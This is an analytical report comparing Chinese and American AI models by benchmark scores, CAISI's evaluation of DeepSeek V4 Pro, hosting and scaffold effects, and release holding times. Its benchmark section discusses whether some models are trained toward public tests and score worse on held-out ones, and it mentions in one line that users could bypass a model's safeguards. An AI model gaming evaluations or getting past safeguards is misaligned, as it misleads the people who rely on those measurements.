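Seed2.0 Pro scores below Claude Opus 4.5 on all five coding benchmarks and above Claude Sonnet 4.5 on two. Opus 4.5 has an ECI score of 149.9 and Sonnet 4.5 has 147.2, while the best Chinese open model that February, Kimi K2.5, had 148.2. Even ByteDance's own coding results therefore give little reason to think that it had a much better coding model than the open ones. But ByteDance says Seed2.0 Pro trails Claude in coding and reports better results in mathematics and image understanding, so the model's general level may have been higher.

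The claims for Seed 2.1 are bolder. According to *字节豆包Seed2.1 正式发布* (杨, 2026), an article on the Chinese news site DoNews, the model matches OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in office tasks, coding and multimodal work. GPT-5.5 has an ECI of 158.6, more than 5 points above any Chinese model scored by August. If Seed 2.1 matched it overall, the American lead among closed models in June would have been under 3 points instead of 8. That is probably too generous to Seed 2.1, because companies choose which tests to report, but the model has no ECI score to check the claim against.

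### Closed models of both countries

The table compares each new Alibaba flagship with the best American closed model available on the day Alibaba released it. The first two rows use Epoch AI's May scores, and the third uses its August scores. The last two columns give the lag, first by release dates and then by the frontier's trend of 14 points a year.

| Date and Chinese closed model | Gap to best US closed model | Usual comparison | Lag by dates | Lag by trend |
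|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 September 2025, Qwen3-Max | 5.1 points | 4.2 points | 6.0 months | 4.3 months |
| 20 April 2026, Qwen 3.6 Max Preview | 7.6 points | 6.1 points | 6.4 months | 6.5 months |
| 19 May 2026, Qwen3.7-Max | 8.1 points | 9.9 points | 6.0 months | 6.9 months |

China's closed models stayed about six months behind the American frontier by release date, even though the gap in points grew by 3. The frontier had gained about 5 points in the six months before Qwen3-Max and about 8 in the six months before Qwen3.7-Max, so the same delay produced a larger gap. Each gap applies only to the day the Chinese model was released. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro three days after Qwen 3.6 Max Preview, widening the gap by 1.6 points.

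In the first two rows, China's best model was open, so the usual comparison gives the right gap between the two countries' best released models. In the last row, it overstates that gap by 1.8 points.

Missing Chinese models can only make these gaps look too large, because adding a model can raise China's closed frontier but never lower it. If Seed2.0 Pro or Seed 2.1 Pro belonged at the top of the Chinese list, the true gap was smaller.

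### Why companies close their models, or don't

In early April 2026, just after Alibaba released Qwen3.6-Plus and Z.ai announced GLM-5-Turbo, ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* argued that Chinese companies could no longer afford to give away their best work. Gulf investors had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Z.ai, compared with roughly $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. The Chinese state was spending heavily on chips but very little on the companies that train models. Closed models bring in revenue and appeal to investors, which matters to companies rushing to go public. They are also partly protected from competition in China, since OpenAI and Anthropic don't serve Chinese users directly.

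ChinaTalk expected open releases to continue, but with models somewhat below the Chinese frontier. It also thought that even a brilliant new DeepSeek model wouldn't change the other companies' finances.

In a Bloomberg Opinion column that the Taipei Times carried that month, Catherine Thorbecke agreed that the companies faced financial pressure but doubted the conclusion. She wrote that Z.ai and MiniMax now had shareholders to satisfy, and that charging for a closed model offered Alibaba a way out of a price war. But open release had also won Chinese companies users they could hardly have reached otherwise, such as the American coding company Cursor, which built its Composer 2 model partly on Kimi K2.5. Thorbecke expected a mixture of open and closed releases.

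Later releases were evidence against ChinaTalk's view. Moonshot, Xiaomi and DeepSeek published new models in late April, and Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026) put the best of them within 6 points of GPT-5.5. Z.ai published GLM-5.2 in June, and in July Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which became China's best model on the ECI. So the open models were not just second-rate models that companies could spare.

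*Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in July in the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's The Strategist, replied both to ChinaTalk and to people who were sure of the opposite. President Xi Jinping had just endorsed "open source and openness" at a conference in Shanghai. The article points out that this slogan dates from 2017 and has covered cloud computing and data sets as well as models. A statement from the same conference asked governments to respect companies' own choices about intellectual property. Xi's endorsement therefore left companies free to close their best models. Reuters had also reported that the government had held talks with the companies about restricting foreign access to those models.

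Technicians at Moonshot said that the company's researchers preferred open release, while its marketing team wanted the income from closed models.

Alibaba's record since then supports both sides. On 19 July it promised to release the weights of Qwen3.8, and The Strategist attributes that promise to Xi's speech. The announcement of Kimi K3 three days earlier may have mattered as much, since it is hard to charge for a closed model when a rival is about to give away a better one. Alibaba released the Qwen3.8 weights in August but withheld those of the September update and Qwen4-Max.

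Developers can also earn money from open models. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Moonshot charged $15 per million output tokens for Kimi K3, up from $4 for Kimi K2.6. K3 is too large for most customers to run themselves, so many will pay Moonshot for access anyway. Alibaba instead used its license, which requires companies that sell access to Qwen3.8-Max, or coding assistants built on it, to get a separate agreement once their revenue passes $50 million a year, according to *Qwen3.8-Max Lands With A Bang*. If such arrangements bring in enough money, the financial case for withholding weights is weaker than ChinaTalk thought.

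### How closing would change the measured gap

When Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Interconnects' *Kimi K3* estimated that a gap of six to nine months had shrunk to perhaps three to five months, and described it as either the gap between open and closed models or the gap between American and Chinese models. The same estimate can apply to both gaps only while China's best model is open.

Suppose that the gap in the usual comparison and the true national gap are both 8 ECI points, and that both countries' best models improve by 14 points a year. If every Chinese company stopped publishing weights, the national gap would still be 8 points a year later, but the gap in the usual comparison would be 22. At 14 points a year, the apparent lag would grow from 7 months to 19.

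A milder change would also make the usual comparison misleading. If Chinese companies sold each new model for six months before publishing its weights, the measured gap would widen by 7 points over the first half-year and then stay at 15. During those six months, China would appear to be making no progress, even though the companies' customers were using better models.

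## The US government's test of DeepSeek V4 Pro: two months behind or eight

On 24 April 2026 DeepSeek released V4 Pro, an open-weight model with 1.6 trillion parameters. A week later CAISI (2026) estimated that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI interpreted DeepSeek's own results as showing that V4 Pro was level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

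CAISI presents its estimate as a gap between the United States and China, but it is equally a gap between closed and open models, since V4 Pro is open-weight and the three American models in CAISI's table are closed. Whether the gap is two months or eight also depends on testing, because DeepSeek and CAISI used different benchmarks and ran the model differently.

### Nine tests and one rating

CAISI compared the models on nine benchmarks in five domains. The scores are percentages of tasks solved.

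| Domain and benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking: CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71 | 46 | 32 | 32 |
| Software: SWE-bench Verified | 81 | 79 | 73 | 74 |
| Software: PortBench (held-out) | 78 | 60 | 41 | 44 |
| Science: FrontierScience | 79 | 72 | 74 | 74 |
| Science: GPQA Diamond | 96 | 91 | 87 | 90 |
| Abstract reasoning: ARC-AGI-2 (held-out) | 79 | 63 | none | 46 |
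| Mathematics: OTIS-AIME 2025 | 100 | 92 | 90 | 97 |
| Mathematics: PUMaC 2024 | 96 | 95 | 93 | 96 |
| Mathematics: SMT 2025 | 99 | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| Estimated rating | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

CAISI wrote PortBench and keeps it private. In this test, a model has to rewrite a command-line tool in another programming language, and hidden test cases check the result. The ARC-AGI-2 puzzles come from a set that only a few outside parties may have seen.

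The rating in the last row comes from item response theory, like the ECI, but from a simpler formula without a slope. For a model of ability θ and a single task of difficulty δ, the chance of success is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

CAISI used a statistical model without the slope, which treats all tasks as equally good at telling strong AI models from weak ones, because it is simple and predicts results well. CAISI fitted it to results from 35 AI models and 16 benchmarks, including some older ones that V4 Pro did not take. It weighted all domains equally, and all benchmarks within a domain equally.

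On the published scale, a 200-point lead triples a model's odds of solving a task (its chance of success divided by its chance of failure). GPT-5.5 is 460 points above V4 Pro, so its odds are 3^(460/200), or about 12.5, times as high. If V4 Pro solves a task 50% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time, and if V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 58% of the time. Opus 4.6 has about three times V4 Pro's odds, and GPT-5.4 mini is too close to V4 Pro to rank.

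The formula assumes that one number can describe a model, which fits V4 Pro poorly because it is near the top in mathematics and far down in hacking. The method is also open to more general doubt, because psychologists developed it for exams with many students and few questions. *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?* (Jiang, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI benchmarks have few models and very many questions, and that the models' abilities may be skewed or clustered. The ± 28 assumes that the formula is right, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

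To convert ratings into a lag in months, CAISI matched V4 Pro with GPT-5, which performs about as well and was released on 7 August 2025. It also fitted trend lines through each country's record-holding models, and these lines are also roughly eight months apart. If GPT-5's rating is about 800, ratings rose by an average of about 54 points a month from GPT-5 to GPT-5.5. At that pace, a rating 100 points higher would have cut V4 Pro's lag by about two months.

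### The three tests behind the disagreement

The two-month figure is CAISI's interpretation of a benchmark table in DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026). DeepSeek never claimed that figure itself. The report says that in reasoning the model trails the frontier "by approximately 3 to 6 months". In DeepSeek's internal tests of agents, V4 Pro came close to Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025. V4 Pro is slightly behind even in the benchmark table, where it beats Opus 4.6 on 8 of the 21 tests with scores for both models, and GPT-5.4 on 6 of 17. DeepSeek and CAISI therefore disagree by less than the contrast between two and eight months suggests.

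CAISI illustrates the disagreement by showing DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks next to others that DeepSeek left out, on which V4 Pro does worse. DeepSeek also left out FrontierScience and all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, and V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on those four, so the omissions are weak evidence that DeepSeek reported only flattering tests.

The gap comes mostly from three benchmarks. On CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2, V4 Pro is on average 16 points behind Opus 4.6 and 35 behind GPT-5.5. On the other six, it is less than a point ahead of Opus 4.6 and 4 points behind GPT-5.5. Those six alone would support the two-month reading. Domains are weighted equally, so the three benchmarks carry half the total weight among the nine tests that V4 Pro took.

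Brand and Lambert (2026) raised this objection in *Latest open artifacts (#21)* two weeks after the evaluation and criticized each of the three tests. They pointed out that CAISI ran V4 Pro on only part of the hacking test and estimated the rest, that PortBench is private, and that CAISI scored ARC-AGI-2 differently from the public leaderboard.

The complaint about scoring is weak. The official ARC-AGI-2 scores of Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 are about 69% and 85%, roughly 6 points above CAISI's, so CAISI's method lowered the American scores too. The partial hacking run adds noise, though explaining a 39-point gap to GPT-5.5 would take a lot of it. The six tests on which V4 Pro does well are not very informative. On GPQA Diamond and the mathematics tests, nearly every score is 90% or higher, which leaves little room for a better model to score higher.

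NIST's December 2025 table gives a better reason to doubt the figure of eight months. It has GPT-5's scores on four of the nine benchmarks, and V4 Pro beats all of them: 74% to 63% on SWE-bench Verified, 90% to 87% on GPQA, 96% to 92% on SMT and 97% to 92% on OTIS-AIME. On ARC-AGI-2, closed models first came near V4 Pro's 46% in November 2025, three months after GPT-5's release. If CAISI's settings had not changed much since the December table, the match with GPT-5 must come mainly from PortBench and hacking, or from how the fit handles tests that were not run on one of the models. On most of the evidence, V4 Pro seems to perform like a model somewhat newer than GPT-5, which would make the lag closer to six months than eight.

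That also fits the ECI better. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points between open and closed models in early 2026 and compared it to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. CAISI rated V4 Pro at GPT-5's level when GPT-5.5 was the leader, so the two testers found almost the same gap in ability. Their estimates in months differ mainly because Epoch AI counts a statistical tie as catching up, and because a small difference in score near GPT-5's level can change the lag by months.

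### Who runs the model

An evaluator tests a closed model by sending questions to a service run by the developer or a cloud partner, where specialists have set the model up. An open-weight model has to run on the evaluator's own machines or a hosting company's. Mistakes in the setup can lower the score, and readers can't tell from a results table whether a model is weak or was badly hosted.

An open model's score can depend heavily on its host. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis tested gpt-oss-120b at eleven hosts, using a mathematics contest. *Open weight LLMs exhibit inconsistent performance across providers* (Willison, 2025) reports that the model scored 93.3% at six hosts, 80% on Microsoft's Azure and 36.7% at a host of heavily compressed models. Azure was running old software that ignored the setting for reasoning effort and always used medium. Microsoft fixed this within days, and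 the model then scored 93.3% on Azure too. Since gpt-oss is American, this handicap applies to open models in general, not just Chinese ones.

Epoch AI calls the choice of host the biggest source of variation in open models' results. In its tests, some hosts cut answers short or returned nothing. Hosts also handled new models worse than established ones, which matters because evaluators want to test a model as soon as it comes out. Moonshot AI's *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* describes widespread differences between the company's own service and other hosts, and offers tests for finding them.

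Bad hosting could also make an open model score worse on held-out tests than on public ones, even if its developer had never trained it towards the public ones. Evaluators could avoid most hosting faults by using the developer's own service, but they are reluctant to send it private questions because its data protection may be weaker. So they tend to use outside hosts for held-out tests in particular.

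CAISI ran V4 Pro itself on rented Nvidia H200 and B200 processors, with DeepSeek's recommended settings, instead of using an outside host. To check the installation, it repeated DeepSeek's GPQA test and got 90%, compared with the 90.1% DeepSeek had reported.

This rules out a gross error, but GPQA is multiple choice, while PortBench and the hacking test require tool use over many steps. Moonshot's tests include long mathematical answers, which reveal faults that short tests miss, and a separate check on tool use, because tool errors build up over a long task. V4 Pro scored 96% to 97% in mathematics, which suggests that long answers worked properly on CAISI's servers, but no published check covers tool use. A hosting fault could therefore have lowered the PortBench and hacking scores, but it is an unlikely explanation for the score on ARC-AGI-2, which is a set of puzzles.

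One advantage of running the weights privately is that DeepSeek never saw the questions. Questions for a closed model pass through a service that its developer or a partner controls, so a held-out test can slowly leak to closed developers. Nothing suggests that this happened with PortBench, but if it did, it would have favored the American models.

### Tools and token budgets

For programming and hacking tasks, a model needs a scaffold, the software that lets it run commands and see the results. CAISI used ReAct for every model, a simple, standard scaffold in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. It also allowed every model 500,000 weighted tokens per task on SWE-bench Verified and 1 million on PortBench and the hacking test.

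CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) explains the weights. Each token the model writes counts in full, each new token it reads counts 23%, and every token sent to it, including repeats, counts another 2%. Repeats matter because a scaffold usually resends the whole history at each step. If a model writes 100,000 tokens and reads 200,000 new ones, and the scaffold sends 10 million in total, the weighted total is 100,000 + 46,000 + 200,000 = 346,000 tokens, more than half of them from repeats.

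DeepSeek allowed V4 Pro far more tokens than CAISI did. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model could take 500 steps with a history of up to 512,000 tokens. If the history grew evenly to that limit, the scaffold would send about 128 million tokens. Counted at 2%, those tokens alone would use 2.56 million, five times CAISI's budget. Few tasks can have needed that many, but the hardest may have needed more than CAISI allowed.

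The two sets of scores on SWE-bench Verified are what one would expect if this mattered:

| SWE-bench Verified | In DeepSeek's report | In CAISI's test | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4 Pro | 80.6 | 74 | −7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 80.8 | 79 | −2 |

CAISI says its scores on this benchmark tend to be lower than other evaluators' because of its prompt, scaffold and budget. But the gap was about 5 points larger for V4 Pro than for Opus 4.6. V4 Pro with maximum reasoning scored no higher in CAISI's test than the 73.6% that DeepSeek got with reasoning switched off.

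Epoch AI found that changing the scaffold changed GPT-5's score on this benchmark by up to 11% and that of the open-weight Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15%, and that weaker models generally depend more on the scaffold. Brand and Lambert therefore want evaluators to run each model in the scaffold it works best with, using prompts written for that model. They mock benchmarks that make porting software look impossible, because programmers have already used AI to port Bun, a large program, from one language to another.

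I think they are right about what a model can do at its best, but as Epoch AI warns, an evaluator who tunes the scaffold for each model may tune it to the test. CAISI does make some allowances, such as using a prompt from Z.ai for the mathematics tests in its July evaluation. Without that prompt, the scores were 5% to 10% lower. If V4 Pro had an extra handicap of 5 points on PortBench, the same as on SWE-bench, that would explain about a third of its 16-point gap to Opus 4.6.

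### Public and held-out tests

CAISI's suite has only two held-out benchmarks, too few to show whether open models generally do worse on unpublished questions. The analysis of 17 benchmarks has more data, with about 110 measurements of the lag across nine public and eight held-out benchmarks. It put open models 4 to 6 months behind on the public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on the held-out ones.

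The analysts divided each benchmark's scores into steps, usually of 5 percentage points. The lag for each step is the time between the first closed model passing it and the first open model passing it. OpenAI's o1-preview passed several steps on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 passed the same ones on 20 January 2025, so each of those steps gives a lag of 4.3 months. The analysts dated each lag to the open model's release and left out steps that no open model had yet passed, so that recent figures would remain comparable with older ones.

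By this measure, the lag was shortest around the release of R1 and has grown since on both kinds of test. CAISI's estimate of eight months falls within the range for held-out tests, and DeepSeek's estimate of three to six months is close to the figures for public tests. Both organizations may have been right about their own kind of test.

The analysts themselves list several reasons for caution:

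- Not every benchmark includes every important model. Claude Opus 4.7 judged which measurements to keep, and the analysts overruled it in some cases, always to include more.
- The older scores, and many of those on public tests, come partly from the developers themselves.
- Some held-out tests are not fully private. OpenAI had access to part of FrontierMath, and closed developers may have seen ARC questions through their services. Both would make the lag on held-out tests look too long.
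- Evaluators often used outside hosts for the open models, which would have the same effect.
- The first model to pass a step has often had some luck. This favors closed models if a benchmark includes more of them.

Most of these problems make the lag on held-out tests look too long, so the true difference between the two kinds of test is probably smaller than in the headline figures. But the analysts suspect that the lag in real work is even longer, because closed developers have more business customers to learn from and care less about benchmarks.

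The public and held-out groups also contain different tests. The public group includes older school-level and general-knowledge exams, while the held-out group mostly tests hard reasoning and unusual programming. A fairer comparison would use published and unpublished questions from the same test.

### Open, Chinese or just behind?

If the difference is real and comes from training towards public tests, such training could be a habit of open developers, of Chinese developers or of any company trying to catch up.

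The analysts repeated their calculation using only Chinese open models. The results were almost the same for the period since July 2024, when Meta released Llama 3.1, and the lag was notably longer before that. The comparison can't distinguish between the explanations, because the two calculations used largely the same models.

Lambert (2026), in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap*, presumes that the leading Chinese open developers focus "slightly more on benchmarks" than the leading American closed ones. He says they want to appear right behind the best closed models, a motive that would apply to any company in second place. He also says the leading American laboratories pay enormous sums for new training environments, which companies that follow, often Chinese, buy later at a steep discount. A follower can therefore keep up, without cheating, on any skill that already has a well-known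 test, but is slower on new skills. Lambert calls it naive to attribute the success of Chinese models to overfitting alone.

CAISI's two software benchmarks allow a rough check because one is public and the other is held out. The scores come from CAISI's May and July evaluations.

| Model | Country and access | SWE-bench Verified (public) | PortBench (held-out) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | US, closed | 87 | 61 |
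| GPT-5.5 | US, closed | 81 | 78 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | US, closed | 79 | 60 |
| GLM-5.2 | China, open-weight | 75 | 42 |
| V4 Pro | China, open-weight | 74 | 44 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | US, closed | 73 | 41 |

Both Chinese models score respectably on the public test and badly on the held-out one, PortBench. So does GPT-5.4 mini, a closed American model whose scores are within 3 points of V4 Pro's on both tests. Claude Opus 4.8 beats GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test but loses by 17 on PortBench. It scores 8 points higher than Opus 4.6 on the public test but barely higher on PortBench. A high public score with a low held-out one is therefore no sign that a model is Chinese or open. The gap may have an innocent explanation, such as PortBench separating models of this level more sharply or measuring a different skill.

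The comparison lacks an American open model's scores on the same held-out tests, since NIST's results for gpt-oss include neither PortBench nor ARC-AGI-2. If a model such as Amazon's Ergo did much worse on these than on public tests, the cause could not be specific to Chinese models. If Ergo did about as well on both kinds of test and a closed Chinese model such as Qwen4-Max did not, the cause would look specific to Chinese models. If both did much worse on the held-out tests, the most likely explanation would be that they are behind the leading models. Ergo trailed closed models badly on Amazon's private tests, but it trailed them almost as badly on some public ones, so those results don't settle the question.

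Chinese open models can do well on held-out tests. The company Gradient reports on its blog that Kimi K3 ranked third on the Vals Index, behind two Claude models. Vals AI, which runs the index, uses private questions written by experts in fields such as law, finance and medicine.

### The cost comparison and the politics

Supporters of Chinese models often argue that a lag of some months matters less if the model is much cheaper. CAISI compared V4 Pro's costs only with those of GPT-5.4 mini, the one American model left after it excluded those that did significantly worse on public benchmarks or cost significantly more per token. On tasks that both models solved, V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's.

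The selection excludes any American model that matches V4 Pro but costs far more, which makes V4 Pro's price advantage look small. The result shows whether a comparable American model is available at a similar price, but not how much a buyer would save by switching from Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.5. The range is wide because DeepSeek charges more than twice as much as OpenAI for new input, but a fifth as much for repeated input and about a quarter less for output. The figures use DeepSeek's own prices, although other companies can host an open-weight model and charge less.

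The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* remarked that CAISI, which ran the test, probably has a political agenda. It contrasted the widening gap between US and Chinese models in CAISI's results with the roughly constant gap on Artificial Analysis' index. Suspicion of an agenda is reasonable, given the conclusions the Commerce Secretary had drawn from CAISI's September 2025 tests.

CAISI's main answer is that it committed to the benchmarks in advance rather than choosing them by their results. That would prevent it from dropping tests on which V4 Pro did well, but it could still have chosen kinds of task at which American models excel, and outsiders cannot repeat PortBench. They can repeat most of the suite, though, and V4 Pro trails GPT-5.5 by the most on the hacking test, which is public. CAISI also reported that V4 Pro was the best Chinese model it had tested and was cheaper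 than its American counterpart on most tests, findings that would not help a campaign against DeepSeek. Outsiders know about the evaluation's weak points, its budget and its reliance on three benchmarks, only because CAISI published them.

A less political problem is that V4 Pro may not have been China's best model, so China's lag may have been shorter than DeepSeek's. V4 Pro was the best Chinese model that CAISI had evaluated, but Kimi K2.6, released four days before it, led the Chinese models in Epoch AI's May scores. Brand and Lambert also thought V4 Pro underperformed for its size.

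### From Kimi K2 Thinking to GLM-5.2

CAISI's chart in May showed the American lead growing, but its evaluations before and after V4 Pro make that less clear. In December 2025, NIST published CAISI's results for Kimi K2 Thinking, which CAISI called only a modest improvement on DeepSeek V3.1. In July 2026, CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released on 16 June, was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. That is a lag of about six months, two less than V4 Pro's.

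Four public benchmarks appear in all three evaluations. The table gives each Chinese model's score minus that of OpenAI's flagship at the time, in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Kimi K2 Thinking minus GPT-5 | V4 Pro minus GPT-5.5 | GLM-5.2 minus GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | −6.8 | −7.4 | −5.7 |
| GPQA Diamond | −3.1 | −5.1 | −4.1 |
| SMT 2025 | +1.3 | −3.0 | −0.9 |
| OTIS-AIME 2025 | −7.6 | −2.9 | −1.4 |
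| Average | −4.1 | −4.6 | −3.0 |

The gap on these tests barely changed between November and June. This is weak evidence against a growing lead, since scores near 100% can't be far apart. But it means the growth on CAISI's chart came from other tests.

The improvement from eight months to six is just as doubtful. GLM-5.2 and V4 Pro score within about 2 points of each other on seven of their eight shared benchmarks. GLM-5.2 is clearly ahead only on the eighth, a hacking benchmark, where it leads by 7 points. Yet CAISI matched V4 Pro with a model from August 2025 and GLM-5.2 with one from December. Between the two evaluations, CAISI dropped abstract reasoning, one of V4 Pro's worst domains, and added a second hacking benchmark. The change in tests could account for much of the apparent progress.

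GLM-5.2 did no better than V4 Pro on PortBench. It scored 41.7% to V4 Pro's 43.8%, a difference well within the margin of error, while Opus 4.6 had scored 60% in May. Z.ai had described GLM-5.2 as roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, and CAISI cited PortBench to dispute this. CAISI's series on general ability ends with GLM-5.2 for now, because its next test of a Chinese model, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), covered only hacking.

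## Claude Mythos Preview and Kimi K3: models held back before release

The lags in the previous sections are the times between public releases, but developers can use their models before the public can. A model's holding time is the time between its first use inside the company and its public release. If American companies hold their models longer than Chinese companies do, comparing released models makes China look closer to the US than it is.

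This became a practical question in the summer of 2026, when Anthropic had a model it would not release to the public and the US government had interrupted or limited access to two others. Moonshot announced Kimi K3 a week after the last of the government's restrictions ended.

### Dates of the 2026 releases

| Model | First use inside the company | Selected partners | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 24 February | 7 April | not released |
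| Claude Fable 5 | no date published | none | 9 June, withdrawn from 12 June to 1 July |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | no date published | 26 June | 9 July |
| Kimi K3 | no date published | none known | 16 July, weights on 27 July |
| GPT-6 Astra | no date published | 3 September | planned for the following days |

According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's technical report on Mythos Preview, early signs during training worried Anthropic enough that it reviewed the model for 24 hours before letting staff use it widely, which it had never done before. Staff got the "first early version" on 24 February, the only internal release date in this section. Anthropic then decided against a general release, mainly because of the model's hacking ability, and offered the model to organizations that maintain important software.

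Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public* that Fable 5 was the first model of this class that anyone could use. Anthropic describes Fable 5 as one of two forms of a new model, so it isn't Mythos Preview with extra safeguards. The other form, Mythos 5, has fewer safeguards and goes only to trusted partners.

Three days after the release, the US government barred all foreign nationals from using either model because officials feared that users could bypass Fable's safeguards. Since the order also covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, the company switched both models off for everyone. Anthropic objected in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the bypass it had been shown revealed only minor flaws, which other public models could also find. The government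 lifted the order on 30 June, and access returned the next day, according to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s advanced Mythos and Fable models*.

OpenAI's delay was shorter. OpenAI said in *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) that it began with a small group of partners at the government's request, and that it did not want such a process to become the norm. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 launches Thursday after a delay forced by the U.S. government* that the Commerce Department approved the public launch after CAISI ran more tests.

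### How far Kimi K3 was behind released models

Axios published *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) the day after Moonshot's announcement. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, argued that Kimi K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S* put the remaining gap at a couple of weeks.

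Moonshot conceded in its announcement that Kimi K3 trails Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall and is noticeably less pleasant to use. Of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published, Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. The first row below comes from The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*, and the others come from Moonshot's table.

| Test | Kimi K3 | Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
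|---|---|---|---|
| Code Arena: Frontend (rating from users' votes) | 1679 | 1631 | 1618 |
| SWE Marathon (long programming tasks) | 42.0 | 35.0 | 39.0 |
| DeepSWE (programming) | 67.5 | 70.0 | 73.0 |
| GDPval-AA v2 (professional work, Elo rating) | 1668 | 1760 | 1748 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 43.5 | 53.3 | 44.5 |

Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Kimi K3 third on its Intelligence Index, behind the same two American models and 13 points above Moonshot's previous flagship. Kimi K3 used 21% fewer output tokens than its predecessor to complete the tests, but its hallucination rate rose from 39% to 51%.

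As reported in the first section, scaling01 put Kimi K3 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Intelligence Index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on the ECI, based on the release dates of the following American models.

| Index | American model just above | American model just below | Lag of Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Fable 5, 9 June | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May | 37 to 49 days |
| ECI | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 February | 133 to 161 days |

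scaling01 trusts the ECI more. Agent tasks and short programming problems make up 58% of the Intelligence Index by weight, and Kimi K3 is at its best in those areas. Moonshot's own 35 tests have a similar slant, with 24 of them covering agents or vision and none covering long documents or advanced mathematics. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was then seven months old.

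This is a good argument about general ability but a weaker one about usefulness, because most customers want a model for programming and office work, and few want one for research mathematics. As scaling01 concedes, the Intelligence Index tracks everyday usefulness well.

#### Epoch AI's score for Kimi K3

The ECI lag was based on an estimated score, because Epoch AI had not yet scored Kimi K3. scaling01 first predicted a score of 158.3 from the model's Intelligence Index result. When some of Epoch AI's benchmark results became available, scaling01 used them and Moonshot's own results to calculate a score of 155.5, which was used for the published lag.

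Epoch AI has since given Kimi K3 a score of 157.3, with a 90% confidence interval of 154.7 to 159.7. This is higher than scaling01's figure mostly because the scale shifted. Fable 5 also rose over the same weeks, from about 160 to 162.5, and its lead over Kimi K3 grew from 4.5 points in July to 5.2 in September.

The estimated lag is still between 4.4 and 5.3 months, since Kimi K3 still falls between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro. Interpolating between those two models gives 4.9 months with Epoch AI's score, compared with scaling01's 5.3. At the lower end of the score's interval, the first American model above Kimi K3 would be GPT-5.2 Pro, for a lag of 7.1 months. At the upper end, it would be GPT-5.5 Pro, for a lag of 2.8 months. Some of the uncertainty in the score affects all models alike, so the real uncertainty in the lag is smaller than this range.

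### What changes when Mythos Preview is included

scaling01's forward-looking lag of 11 months, from 7 April 2026 to 7 March 2027, comes from the trend line through all record-setting Chinese models. Separate trend lines for Moonshot and Z.ai reached Mythos Preview's score in the last days of December 2026, after 8.6 and 8.8 months.

Mythos Preview has no ECI score from Epoch AI. Anthropic published a score on its own version of the index, which outsiders converted to Epoch's scale. Two such conversions gave 161 and 161.5, and scaling01 used 161, with a 90% interval of 158 to 166. The starting date of 7 April was also scaling01's choice. Starting from 24 February would make the 11 months more than 12.

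On the ECI, adding Mythos Preview changes only the forward-looking lag. The backward-looking lag depends on when an American model first passed Kimi K3's score. GPT-5.4 Pro had done that by 5 March, so a stronger model that appeared in April can't change the date. The forward-looking lag depends on the leader's score, so a stronger leader makes it longer.

That doesn't hold for the Intelligence Index, where Kimi K3's 37-day lag is measured from the release of Fable 5. If Mythos Preview had been scored on that index and matched Fable 5, the lag would be measured from 7 April and would be 100 days (3.3 months). Measured from the internal date of 24 February, it would be 142 days (4.7 months). The ECI lag would then also be measured from 24 February and be 142 days, because that date is nine days before the release of GPT-5.4 Pro.

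The two indices differ by about three months on how far Kimi K3 was behind released models, but they could give the same figure for how long Anthropic had already had a better model. The low figure on the Intelligence Index is due in large part to Anthropic's decision to withhold Mythos Preview from the public.

### The correction for holding time

Those 142 days run from an American model's internal use to a Chinese model's public release, which makes the comparison unfair to China. A fair comparison has to account for how long each side held its model before release.

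Suppose that an American company first uses a model of some given ability on date A and releases it after a holding time H(US). A Chinese company first uses an equally able model on date B and releases it after H(China). Then

lag between released models = (B + H(China)) − (A + H(US))

lag between internal models = B − A

and therefore

lag between internal models = lag between released models + H(US) − H(China)

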